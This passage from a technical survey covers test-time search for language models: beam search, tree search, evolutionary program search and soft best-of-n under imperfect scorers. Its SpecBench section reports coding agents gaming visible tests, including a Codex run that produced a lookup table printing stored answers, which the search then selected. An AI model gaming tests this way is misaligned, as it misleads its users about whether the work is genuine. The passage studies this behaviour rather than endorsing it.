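*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) points out that beam search can fail even when the scorer gives the exact average outcome from every prefix. One reason is that a search can try several continuations and keep the best. Suppose every continuation of one prefix has a quality of 0.6, while those of another have a quality of 0 or 1 with equal probability. A beam of width 1 keeps the first prefix because its average is higher, but the better of two continuations of the second has an average quality of 0.75.

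Small scoring errors can also add up over many steps. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example where each step is a, b or c, and an output is acceptable if it contains no c. All unfinished outputs of the same length without a c are equally promising, but the scorer slightly overrates those that have just added an a. They analyse a procedure that draws each step at random in proportion to its base probability times its score, and show that the excess of a's in the outputs becomes more noticeable as the outputs get longer.

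Beam search would go wrong faster on this example. If it considers all three next steps for every survivor, then once the beam is full, candidates ending in a fill it in every round, so only a's are added from then on. Beam search uses only the ranking of candidates, so an erroneous bonus of 0.1% has the same effect as one of 10%.

Beam search's performance therefore depends heavily on the PRM. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares several PRMs for the same base model, keeping four candidates per round and sampling 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each. The paper's own PRM, trained on both individual steps and final answers, performed best. A PRM trained only on final answers was competitive, while one trained on automatically generated step labels did much worse, and its results varied more with the number of continuations.

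### A proposed limit on beam width

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derive a limit on the number of useful candidates from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. They consider one round of selection among n candidates, of which exactly one is correct. Each score is the candidate's quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The correct candidate's quality is higher by Δ. The argument has three steps:

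1. The correct candidate's average score is Δ above the average score of the wrong ones.
2. The best of the n − 1 wrong candidates scores about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) above that average, because it benefits most from the noise. This is the winner's curse again.
3. The correct candidate stays ahead only if Δ > σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). Solving for n gives the limit

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

In the experiments, a beam of width k continues each of its k survivors k times, which produces k² candidates per round. If n̂ is the limit on useful candidates, the largest useful width is √n̂, rounded down. When Δ = σ, the limit is 2.6 candidates, so no beam wider than 1 should help. The limit rises to 16 candidates (width 4) at Δ = 2.33σ and 91 (width 9) at Δ = 3σ. A modest improvement in the scorer should therefore justify a much wider beam.

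Dalal and colleagues tested two scorers on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. The base models had 7 to 8 billion parameters. The first scorer was the base model's perplexity, the exponential of its average surprisal per token, and lower values counted as better. The second was Math-Shepherd, a 7-billion-parameter PRM that rated the latest step. They sampled at temperature 0.7 and ran each setting three times with different random seeds. They did not test beams wider than 4 because, at that width, one run on one subject already took about a week on a single A100 processor.

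| Base model and scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 | Change from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity | 71.3% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 71.4% | +0.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity | 59.7% | 58.4% | 58.5% | 54.3% | −5.4 |
| Mistral-7B, perplexity | 42.4% | 42.0% | 41.0% | 38.5% | −3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PRM | 71.7% | 73.8% | 73.9% | 75.1% | +3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PRM | 59.2% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.4% | +6.2 |
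| Mistral-7B, PRM | 42.3% | 50.8% | 47.9% | 51.2% | +8.9 |

The contrast between the scorers is convincing, since all three models did better with the PRM at every width above 1. The declines under perplexity are less certain. At width 4, the standard errors were 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral, so either could be chance. However, both widths used the same subjects, so comparing the widths subject by subject might be more precise.

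Dalal and colleagues also examined Mistral's individual choices on biology questions, where accuracy fell from 63.0% at beam width 1 to 59.7% at width 4. In one round, the search dropped a correct candidate because a wrong one scored 0.009 higher. The top two scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of 2,770 rounds. On 25 questions that the model answered correctly at width 1 but wrongly at width 4, the wrong answers consistently scored higher.

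That last comparison is weak evidence that the score is misleading. Beam search selects for high scores, so answers from width 4 will usually score higher whether they are right or wrong. The cases in which width 4 corrected an error would probably show the same pattern. Small gaps between the top two scores are also harmless if both candidates are equally good.

### Does noise explain the decline?

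Selection can still be better than no selection beyond the limit n̂. The derivation of n̂ compares the correct candidate with the best wrong one, but without selection the model returns a random candidate, which is usually wrong if only one in n is correct.

As shown earlier, choosing by a score whose errors are independent of quality can't do worse on average than a random draw. The model used by Dalal and colleagues meets this condition because all candidates have the same noise, so one round of selection can't reduce accuracy with any number of candidates. With one correct candidate among 16 and Δ = σ, selection picks it 26% of the time and a random draw 6% of the time, even though the formula's limit is 2.6 candidates. With Δ = 2.33σ, which raises the limit to 16, selection picks it 70% of the time.

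Accuracy keeps rising with the number of candidates if the noise is normal and each candidate has the same chance of being correct. The middle column of the table assumes that half the base model's candidates are correct and Δ = σ. The last column uses unequal noise, with a standard deviation of 1 for correct candidates' scores and 1.5 for wrong candidates' scores. Correct candidates still score 0.5 higher on average.

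| Candidates | Accuracy with equal noise | Accuracy if wrong candidates' scores vary more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 63% | 55% |
| 4 | 74% | 55% |
| 16 | 86% | 44% |

Equal noise therefore can't explain the results for Llama and Mistral in a single round, but unequal noise could. Wrong answers' scores did vary more in most of the reward-model comparisons described earlier. In this example, a trial with width 2, which has four candidates per round, would wrongly suggest that width 4 is safe. Dalal and colleagues recommend this kind of trial, comparing widths 1 and 2 on a small set of questions. A lack of improvement at width 2 is a good reason to be cautious, but an improvement doesn't guarantee that wider beams will help.

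A second possible explanation is that on some questions, answers with lower perplexity are more often wrong. Zenn and Geiping's findings make this plausible, since the correlation between probability and correctness was lower on prompts where the model did badly. Qwen, the most accurate of the three base models, was also the only one whose accuracy did not fall.

Dalal and colleagues' method of computing perplexity might have contributed. They averaged over the prompt as well as the reasoning, and a model usually assigns lower surprisal to its own text than to a person's. Suppose a 100-token prompt has an average surprisal of 3 and the model's reasoning has an average of 0.3. The perplexity is 5.2 with 100 tokens of reasoning and 2.7 with 300. Longer steps would then score better regardless of their content. Agarwal and colleagues found that longer answers from models without reasoning training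 were less often correct. Comparing the lengths of selected and rejected steps would show whether Dalal and colleagues' scorer favored longer ones.

A third explanation is that small effects accumulate over a search of up to 24 rounds. If each round multiplies the odds of a correct ending by 0.99, 24 rounds reduce accuracy from 60% to 54%, about the decline seen with Llama. The effect of a single round would be hard to notice, so experimenters would have to complete both the selected and the rejected prefixes many times and compare how often each group ends correctly.

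The experiment doesn't test the formula itself, because Dalal and colleagues never measured Δ and σ. They inferred a limit of 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the PRM from the accuracy results. Any scorer whose ratings rise with the chance of success should produce gains like the PRM's, so those gains don't favour this theory over others. Their advice to improve the scorer before widening the beam still makes sense. They also suggest subtracting the estimated winner's curse from the highest score. Subtracting the same amount from every score, like shrinking scores towards the average, would improve the forecast without improving the choice.

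### Beams that resemble one another

A beam can fill up with near-copies even without the chance losses described in the previous section. Suppose one prefix has a probability of 0.5 and another 0.1, and the first has three continuations with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The extended sequences then have probabilities of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15. No extension of the second prefix can exceed 0.1, so a beam of width 3 drops that prefix in one round. Unlike a chance loss, this happens every time the search runs on the same prompt.

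Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Diverse Beam Search*, observed that most finished outputs came from a single high-scoring beam and differed only slightly. They divide the beam into groups. At each step, the first group chooses its tokens as usual, and each later group chooses with a penalty on the tokens that earlier groups have just chosen. If "the" has a log-probability of −0.4 and "a" has −0.7, a penalty of 0.5 lowers the score of "the" to −0.9, so the second group chooses "a". The first group is an ordinary beam search with a smaller beam, so the method's most probable output is at least as probable as that smaller search's.

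Diverse beam search increases variety only moderately. In *Massive-scale Decoding for Text Generation using Lattices*, Xu, Jonnalagadda and Durrett (2021) measured the overlap between pairs of news summaries using BLEU, where a higher score means greater similarity. The score was 87 for ordinary beam search, 79 for diverse beam search and 50 to 57 for random sampling from the more likely tokens. Penalising repeated words can make two outputs start differently and still describe the same thing. Xu and colleagues also found that probability hardly predicted which summary in a beam was closest to a human one (a correlation of 0.09), so the search had discarded other summaries for little benefit.

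*SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026), a method from Amazon Web Services, uses beam search to improve the instructions given to a language model. Each candidate is a complete prompt, which another model criticises and rewrites. The search selects from both the prompts and their rewrites, so the best score never falls as long as the program keeps the scores it first measured.

The program reserves some places for prompts whose parent differs from that of the leading prompts, so that the descendants of one early winner don't take over. A prompt qualifies if it scores at least a set fraction of the leader's score. Acharya and colleagues prove that at least one qualifying prompt survives whenever one exists. The guarantee covers only the immediate parent, since all prompts descend from the same original, and prompts with different parents can still be nearly identical.

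On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, a beam of width 4 without reserved places scored about 0.21 in all 13 rounds. Every version with at least one reserved place exceeded 0.92 by the fourth round. The effect was far weaker on other benchmarks, and Acharya and colleagues describe the reserved places as insurance against collapse. The gain on BBH is so large that one rewrite may have caused most of it, in which case the result also depends on whether that rewrite happened to appear.

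Reserving places for other parents doesn't change what the scorer rewards. In a separate test, Acharya and colleagues added seven rules to a prompt for judging the sentiment of short texts. One rule required the model to refer any text that mentioned "film" or "movie" to a person, which reduced accuracy on 26% of the examples. When the search could edit the rules, accuracy rose by about 10 points compared with a version with locked rules, but a measure that also counted obedience to the rules fell by about 17 points. The search didn't change the other kinds of rule, as expected if breaking them brought no reward.

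Locking the rules kept them word for word in every candidate prompt but did not fully preserve compliance. The model followed the rules 96.5% of the time with the original prompt and 66.8% of the time after optimisation. Selection had favoured changes elsewhere in the prompt that made the model less likely to follow them.

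## What does tree search select for?

Tree search selects for openings whose finished outputs have scored well so far, whether or not those scores were right. Repeated visits to an opening correct a score that was too high by luck, but not an error shared by every output with that opening, such as extra credit for a confident style. In searches that rewrite whole programs, the candidates also depend on the rewriting model's tendencies.

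### How the search divides its visits

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) repeatedly follows the branches with the highest UCT value, which is a branch's average score plus a bonus for having had few visits. Each newly scored output then changes the averages along its path. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, give the usual update for a step with n earlier visits:

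new average = (n × old average + new score) / (n + 1)

In the question about rolling at least one six in four throws, a beam of width 2 dropped the best opening, "find the chance of no six", because its early score was the lowest of the three. Suppose MCTS scores only finished outputs, with c = 0.5 in the UCT formula from the first section. A correct answer scores 0.90, the wrong answer from adding 1/6 four times scores 0.55, and an answer with a calculation error scores 0.30.

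| Pass | Opening visited | Score | Opening's average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add 1/6 four times | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | Add the chances of one to four sixes | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | Find the chance of no six | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | Find the chance of no six | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 5 | Add 1/6 four times | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 6 | Find the chance of no six | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 7 | Find the chance of no six | 0.90 | 0.75 |

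Before the fifth pass, the UCT values are 0.55 + 0.59 = 1.14 for adding 1/6 four times, 0.60 + 0.42 = 1.02 for "no six", and 0.30 + 0.59 = 0.89 for the remaining opening. The search therefore tries the wrong method again, but that method's score doesn't improve, and "no six" leads from then on.

By the seventh pass, the "no six" opening has two continuations, one from pass 4 that scored 0.30 and one from pass 6 that scored 0.90. Each has had one visit, so the search picks the one with the higher score. It then uses the new score of 0.90 to update the averages for that continuation (0.90 over two visits), the opening (0.75 over four) and the root (0.63 over seven).

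Tree of Thoughts, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2023, also explores partial solutions but doesn't average results in this way. It uses a language model to rate each partial solution. One version keeps the best few at every level, which makes it a beam search. Another follows the most promising one and backtracks when the rating falls below a threshold. Neither version uses the scores of finished outputs to revise the rating of a partial solution.

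The UCT rule also depends on what counts as a separate branch. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, point out that the standard rule counts visits separately for different wordings of the same strategy. If the base model words one strategy in four ways and another in only one, and all five branches score equally, the first strategy gets about four-fifths of the visits. The search then favours strategies that the model can phrase in many ways, even though this doesn't raise their scores. Replacing the standard counts with learned ones that address this raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 3.8 percentage points with one language model and 2.7 with another.

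### Averages and maxima

An average can correct luck but not a shared error. Suppose a finished output's score contains one error common to all outputs from the same opening and another that varies independently between them, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The opening's average after m visits has an error with standard deviation

√( 0.2² + 0.2²/m )

This falls from 0.28 after one visit to 0.21 after 16, and never drops below 0.20. Overestimates also tend to shrink faster than underestimates, because the search visits branches with high averages more often, and more visits make the averages more accurate. If a branch's average is too low, the search may not return to it until its exploration bonus has grown.

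Some programs pass back the highest score found below a branch instead of the average. Dam, Klink and colleagues (2019) explain in *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that the average underestimates the value of the best continuation, while the maximum overestimates it. They propose a power mean, which raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026) still uses this formula.

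Compare a branch with scores of 0.60, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.70 with one that has scored 0.40 three times and 0.95 once:

| Value passed back | Steady branch | Branch with one high score |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Power mean, p = 2 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Power mean, p = 4 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Maximum | 0.70 | 0.95 |

If the second branch scores 0.40 on its next four visits, its average falls to 0.47, but its maximum stays at 0.95. The maximum is the right value to use if the 0.95 is accurate, since the program can return that output. If the 0.95 is a scoring error, a search that uses the maximum keeps visiting a poor branch.

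The way people combine scores roughly follows how reliable the scorer is. Wei and colleagues list the maximum as typical for code generation, where tests check the result, and averages or sums for mathematics. For answers based on retrieved documents, they list the minimum, because one bad step can spoil the answer.

Averaging reduces the influence of a lucky score on the search, but not necessarily on the final answer. If the program returns the highest-scoring output it has found, it returns the one that scored 0.95 under either rule. To avoid this, the program can choose the opening with the best average, then choose each later step the same way.

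Averaging also makes a branch with one excellent continuation and many bad ones look poor until the search has concentrated on the excellent one. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that more search can lead to worse decisions, even with a perfect scorer, in synthetic two-player games where every suboptimal move by the winning side gives the win away. Their proof requires an exploration constant of at least √(N³ / (2 ln N)), about 330 for 100 positions, which makes the search spread its visits almost evenly. Their experiments suggest that the problem also occurs under a range of other conditions. Language-model searches have no opponent, so for them the result is only a warning against averaging too broadly.

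### Returning to a neglected branch

Going back helps if an opening's early score was wrong and the scores of its finished outputs are more reliable. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, found that a process reward model's score had a correlation of about 0.5 with the correctness of the final answer near the end of a solution, but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier.

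Early mistakes are also common enough to matter. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) traced the failures of a beam search that kept eight of 64 prefixes at each step. A prefix counted as valid if at least one of several completions sampled from it reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failures, depending on the model and the problems, the beam search had generated valid prefixes at some step but kept none of them. A tree search could have gone back to those prefixes. These percentages are a generous estimate of how many failures it could fix, because a prefix counts as valid even if most of its completions fail.

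Returning to old branches is harmful if the scorer strongly overrates a few rare outputs. Suppose one finished output in 200 contains a flaw that earns it a higher score than any correct answer. A beam that finishes eight outputs has about a 4% chance of finding such an output, while a tree search that finishes 128 has about a 47% chance, even if it explores at random. After finding one, the tree search also directs more visits to nearby branches, where similar flaws may be more common.

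Cinquin and colleagues compared the methods on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and its matching PRM:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, using the final score | 72.7% |
| Beam search, width 4, using cumulative scores | 71.9% |
| Greedy search, best of six next steps | 71.6% |
| MCTS, using final scores only | 71.2% |
| Best-first search | 46.0% |

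MCTS, beam search and best-of-8 did not differ significantly, although the tree searches generated considerably more tokens. On 79.8% of problems, at least one of the eight independent samples was correct, so a better scorer could have improved the results without any search.

Best-first search always extends the prefix with the highest PRM score anywhere in the tree. Greedy search uses the same PRM but never goes back, and it was 26 points more accurate. Being able to go back therefore seems to lower accuracy when the search relies on scores for unfinished work, though best-first search also completed fewer outputs. Cinquin and colleagues tried to make best-first search favour deeper prefixes by multiplying each score by the maximum depth minus the current depth. As printed, that formula favours shallower prefixes, and accuracy reached only 48.1%.

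### When deeper search lowers the score

The clearest early evidence that more search can hurt comes from *Improve Agents without Retraining* (Hallak, Dalal and colleagues, 2021), which added tree search to trained Atari agents. The search tried every sequence of moves up to a given depth in an exact copy of the game, estimated the value of each resulting position with the agent's learned value function, and chose the first move of the best sequence. In many games, the search lowered the agent's score, sometimes to the level of random play, and the loss was greatest at a depth of one move.

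The value function was less accurate for positions that the agent had rarely reached in training. In *Breakout*, an agent about to miss the ball correctly preferred to move left. A one-move search gave moving left a low value because the agent was about to lose the game, but it overestimated the value of the unfamiliar positions after other moves, so the agent moved right.

Choosing the maximum turns this difference in accuracy into a bias. Let A be the number of possible moves and d the search depth. Let σ_o be the standard deviation of the value errors after the agent's preferred move and σ_e the larger one after other moves. Before discounting for later rewards, the other moves have an unfair advantage of about

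√(2 ln A) × (σ_e √d − σ_o √(d − 1)) − (σ_e − σ_o)/2

With σ_o = 1, σ_e = 2 and a depth of 2, this is 2.5 for a game with four moves and 3.9 for one with 18. Performance fell most in *Frostbite*, which has 18 moves. There, the search and the original agent chose the same move in only 2% of positions.

Subtracting a scaled version of this advantage from the other moves made the scores rise steadily with depth. In one game, they reached about five times the original at depth 4. This correction applies only to some moves, so it can change which move the search chooses, unlike the uniform correction proposed for beam search.

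Searching deeper in Atari also adds exact information, because the game supplies the real rewards along the way. A language model's partial solution usually gets no real reward until someone can check the answer. Searching deeper may therefore protect less against a bad scorer in mathematics than it did in these games.

### Maximin search

A scorer that overrates one solution will often overrate similar ones too. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, address this by choosing the surviving prefixes as a group. Their maximin method looks for the group with the largest value of

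sum of PRM scores − B √( sum of similarities over all ordered pairs )

The pairs include each prefix with itself, at a similarity of 1. The subtracted term is the largest amount by which the PRM could have overrated the group, if its errors vary smoothly between similar prefixes and B limits their size. The method therefore maximises the group's worst-case total.

Suppose B is 0.3 and two prefixes can survive. Ordinary beam search would keep two near-copies with scores of 0.90 and 0.88. Their penalty is 0.3 × √4 = 0.60, so their combined value is 1.18. Replacing the second with an unrelated prefix that scores 0.75 reduces the penalty to 0.3 × √2 = 0.42 and raises the value to 1.23.

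Joo and Klabjan tested the method on GSM8K, MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, with two small language models and budgets of 16 and 64 candidates. It had the best or joint-best accuracy in 14 of 16 settings. These are the results for 64 candidates:

| Model and benchmark | Best-of-n | PRM beam search | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 88.4% | 87.5% | 89.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
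| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 15.6% | 16.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GSM8K | 89.6% | 91.4% | 91.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, AIME 2024 | 5.6% | 7.8% | 8.9% |

They report average relative gains of 17% to 35% over ordinary PRM beam search. Their individual results average about 16%, and nearly all of that gain comes from AIME, where a few problems make a large relative difference. In one setting, accuracy doubled from 4.4% to 8.9%, which is four more correct answers in 90 attempts. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the average gain was a modest but more reliable 1.9 percentage points.

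Another test, on 100 MATH-500 problems, added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the PRM's scores. Accuracy fell by a relative 12.7% for beam search and 1.4% for maximin. The noise was independent for each score, so the test didn't directly measure the effect of the shared errors that the penalty is meant to limit.

All the experiments used step-by-step beam search. Joo and Klabjan argue that MCTS has the same basic problem because it also repeatedly favours prefixes that the scorer overrates. However, their analysis of how errors accumulate assumes that losing every good prefix is irreversible, which isn't true of MCTS.

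### More rollouts

A rollout is one completed and scored pass of the search. Few clear cases show more rollouts lowering a language model's accuracy. *MITS* (2025) reports that on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of RAP, an MCTS method, sometimes fell as rollouts increased. Another method, rStar, kept improving. According to Wei and colleagues, RAP uses the language model's own predictions as rewards, while rStar scores finished answers by majority vote. This could explain the different results, but the methods also differ in other ways.

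*OPTS-TTPO* (2026) offers a better-controlled comparison of two ways to guide the search, using the same model, 902 prompts and starting answers for both. When the actual reward guided the search, performance rose with every increase in the search budget. When a learned value function guided it, performance on two benchmarks, AIME 2025 and MinervaMath, peaked before the largest budget. The average over all prompts still rose with every increase, but by 0.011 in total, compared with 0.071 for the actual reward.

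For code generation, *RPM-MCTS* (2025) found that the accuracy of every method it compared rose with the first rollouts and then levelled off. So in these experiments, an imperfect scorer usually leads to a smaller gain, and on some benchmarks to a decline.

### Searches that rewrite whole candidates

In evolutionary program search, each candidate is a complete program. The search picks a parent, and a language model reads it and writes a changed version. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, describe such a system for machine-learning research. It ranks N programs by score and picks the program at rank r as a parent with a probability proportional to

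(N − r + 1)^(1/T)

With ten programs and T = 1, the best program has an 18% chance of becoming the parent and the worst has a 2% chance. At T = 0.2, the best program's chance rises to 45%. An agent then edits the parent, or combines two parents, and can run experiments before submitting the result.

Inheritance is only partial here, because a rewrite can drop any part of the original, whereas a continuation in beam search contains its whole prefix. The changes are also far from random, since the model's edits reflect its own tendencies and may target whatever raised or lowered the score. Both effects belong to the second term of the Price equation, the average change in the survivors.

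Suppose 10% of the functions in a starting program have explanatory comments, and the model comments 60% of functions when left to itself. The scorer gives slightly lower scores to programs with more comments, so selection lowers the commented share by 2 percentage points each round. Rewriting then moves the share a quarter of the way towards 60%. The share reaches about 52% after ten rounds and eventually settles at 54%, because rewriting adds comments faster than selection removes them until then. Length, error checks and a tendency to add patches instead of reorganising code could increase in the same way, even if they don't affect the score.

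A control run can separate the effect of selection from the effect of rewriting. If the same model rewrites parents chosen at random, selection has no systematic effect, and any consistent change in a trait comes from the rewriting. The control doesn't fully predict a normal run, because the model may change high-scoring parents differently from low-scoring ones.

The quality of the rewriting may matter more than how the search is structured. *FML-bench* (2026) found that a simple method that keeps a change only if it improves the score did as well overall as a tree-search agent on 18 machine-learning research tasks.

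Selection can still favour lucky candidates if scores vary between evaluations. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe how favourable data splits and program bugs let worse programs survive in earlier systems. They fixed the splits, hid the test labels from the agents and chose the final program on data that the search had not used. The average percentile rank then rose from 81.5 after 24 hours to 83.1 after 72. They conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorisation of the data, caused the declines that others reported in longer searches.

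### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when visible tests guide this kind of search. Its 30 tasks range from a program that reads data files to an operating-system kernel. For each task, the coding agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. Hidden tests combine the same features as a real user would. The reward-hacking gap is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

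They tested OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode with several language models. Each agent worked under three search strategies:

- AIDE, a tree search that usually extends the highest-scoring program and can branch;
- Linear, which keeps revising one program and returns the last version;
- Autoresearch, which also follows one chain but keeps the version with the best visible score.

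Most combinations passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gaps varied widely. Claude Code's gap was 43 to 48 percentage points under all three strategies. Codex had its largest gap with Autoresearch, and OpenCode had its largest with AIDE, so no strategy consistently had the smallest gap. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew with task size, by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program.

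The typical gap, averaged over the middle half of runs, stayed above zero throughout. It grew late in the search for Codex and Claude Code. Among the search strategies, it grew with AIDE and Linear but stayed flatter with Autoresearch. The 90th-percentile gap remained high and often grew.

The gap grows even under Linear, which doesn't choose between versions, so selection by score isn't necessary for it to grow. Apart from any choices the agent makes within a step, all of the growth under Linear comes from rewriting. An agent that sees which tests fail can add a fix for each one without building the shared structure that the features need to work together.

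Selection can favour the worse program, as it did in one AIDE run. Codex wrote a genuine C compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It also wrote a 2,900-line lookup table that recognised the visible test programs and printed stored answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and AIDE selected it. Deliberate exploits like this were rare, and features that worked separately but not together were much more common.

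The gap can grow even as a program improves. If a program's visible pass rate rises from 60% to 95% and its hidden pass rate from 50% to 65%, the gap grows from 10 points to 30. The gap can also reflect the difficulty of the task rather than gaming of the tests. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on an SQL database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler. On several other tasks it barely changed, which suggests that the agents had trouble building those combinations even when the visible tests covered them.

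## Which changes to the selection rule reduce unwanted effects?

Selecting less strongly and limiting the influence of extreme scores both reduce the harm a faulty scorer can do, although best-of-n with a well-chosen n often does about as well. Penalising one unwanted trait can reduce it but increase others correlated with it. An engineer needs some measurement of true quality or of the trait in question to decide how strongly to apply any of these remedies.

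### Softer selection

The simplest way to weaken selection is to draw fewer candidates. Soft best-of-n keeps the number of candidates and makes the choice partly random. It returns candidate i with probability

exp(λsᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λsⱼ)

where sᵢ is the candidate's score and λ sets how strongly the program favours high scores. With λ = 0 the program picks at random, and with a very large λ it always picks the top scorer. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that, for a fixed λ, the outputs approach exponential reweighting by the score as n grows. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and λ = 6, about 200 candidates bring the KL divergence between the two below 0.01 nats. Beyond that point, extra candidates hardly strengthen selection.

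Khalaf and colleagues replace each score with its quantile U and look for the λ that gives the highest average true quality. For a single batch, pᵢ is the chance of returning candidate i, and yᵢ is its true quality.

1. As λ increases, pᵢ changes at the rate pᵢ(Uᵢ − Ū), where Ū is the batch's average quantile weighted by these chances. Candidates above the average gain probability and candidates below it lose some.
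2. The expected quality of the returned answer, Σ pᵢyᵢ, therefore changes at the rate Σ pᵢyᵢ(Uᵢ − Ū).
3. That sum is the covariance of quality and score quantile within the batch, with each candidate weighted by its chance of being returned.
4. Averaging over batches gives the rate of change for the whole procedure. At the best λ this rate is zero, unless the best choice is no selection at all or ordinary best-of-n.

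With very many candidates, all batches look alike, and the condition is that quality and score quantile have zero covariance among the selected answers, as Khalaf and colleagues write in their main text. For small n, the exact condition is that the average covariance within a batch is zero, which they give in their appendix. The covariance across all selected answers also includes differences between batches, which λ can't affect because it only influences the choice within a batch.

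With the earlier scorer that rewards references, fabricated citations are common among answers scoring in the bottom half and again in the top 1%. When there are many candidates, soft best-of-n returns them least often at about λ = 5.9, where the selected answers with a fabricated citation have the same average score quantile as those without one. With 256 candidates, soft best-of-n at this λ returns a fabricated citation about 4% of the time, compared with 46% for ordinary best-of-n. But ordinary best-of-5 does so only 3.1% of the time, with far fewer draws. In this case, softening helps when there are too many candidates, but it does no better than drawing fewer.

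Khalaf and colleagues also measure their main gain against best-of-n with the same number of candidates. In one version of their synthetic experiment, the proxy was misleading only in the top 5% of scores. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with the best λ gave roughly 10% more true quality than best-of-n. At n = 50, 92% of batches contain a response from the misleading 5%, and best-of-n picks one in each of those batches. In their tests with learned proxies, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ reached the peak in true quality without the later decline.

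They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which makes one draw plus a random number of further draws from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and returns the top scorer. The winner's quantile is below u if the first draw is, which has probability u, and if all the further draws are, which has probability e^(−μ(1−u)) after averaging over their number. The slope of the product gives the weight on an output at quantile u:

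(1 + μu) e^(−μ(1−u))

Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats above the lowest possible for the same average score quantile. Best-of-2 exceeds that minimum by about 0.02 nats, so the improvement is small. A practical advantage is that μ can take any positive value, while n must be a whole number. But Best-of-Poisson is near-optimal only for the proxy score. As μ grows, true quality rises and then collapses, much as it does under best-of-n.

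HedgeTune, from the same paper, is a program that sets n, λ or μ. It uses a sample of outputs with both proxy scores and true-quality labels to find the setting where the slope of average quality is zero. The labels can come from a judge or reward model that takes too much compute to run on every request. As shown earlier, this search can choose the wrong setting. Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that their single-turn guarantee doesn't apply to soft best-of-n, and that ordinary estimates for it can be numerically unstable.

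For best-of-n, an engineer with such labels can avoid the slope by forecasting quality at every n, using the same method as for any other trait, and choosing the n with the highest forecast. This requires a sample with enough high-scoring outputs.

### Limiting the weight of extreme scores

In best-of-n, n determines both how widely the program searches and how heavily it relies on the highest scores. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, separate the two with a method called InferenceTimePessimism. Their theory measures regret, the difference in average true quality between the selected answers and those of a better model, called the target.

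For each output, let w be its probability under the target divided by its probability under the base model. Coverage, C, is the average of w over the target's outputs, which equals the average of w² over the base model's outputs. A low C means the base model already produces the target's outputs fairly often. If the target returns only the best 1% of the base model's outputs, then w = 100 for each of them and C = 100.

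Coverage matters because a scorer that is accurate on average can be wrong about exactly the outputs that the target favours. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the scores over the base model's outputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error over the target's outputs is at most

√( average of w² × average squared error ) = √C · ε

On a quality scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.2 on the best 1% of outputs and none elsewhere gives an ε of only 0.02. With C = 100, √C · ε is 0.2, the full error on those outputs. Huang and colleagues prove that every selection method has cases where its regret is at least a quarter of √C · ε, which is 0.05 here, no matter how many candidates it draws.

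Their upper bound for best-of-n, leaving out constants and logarithms, is

C/n + √n · ε

The first term is the loss from not drawing good enough answers, and it falls with n. The second is the loss from scoring errors, and it grows with n because best-of-n can make an output up to n times as likely. At the best n, their sum is of the order of the cube root of Cε², whereas the lower bound is of the order of its square root. If Cε² is 0.001, these are about 0.10 and 0.03. Huang and colleagues construct cases where no n gives best-of-n a better rate in ε than the cube root. The gap closes if w is about equal for all of the target's outputs, rather than much larger for a few.

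InferenceTimePessimism chooses weights that maximise

average score − β × χ²

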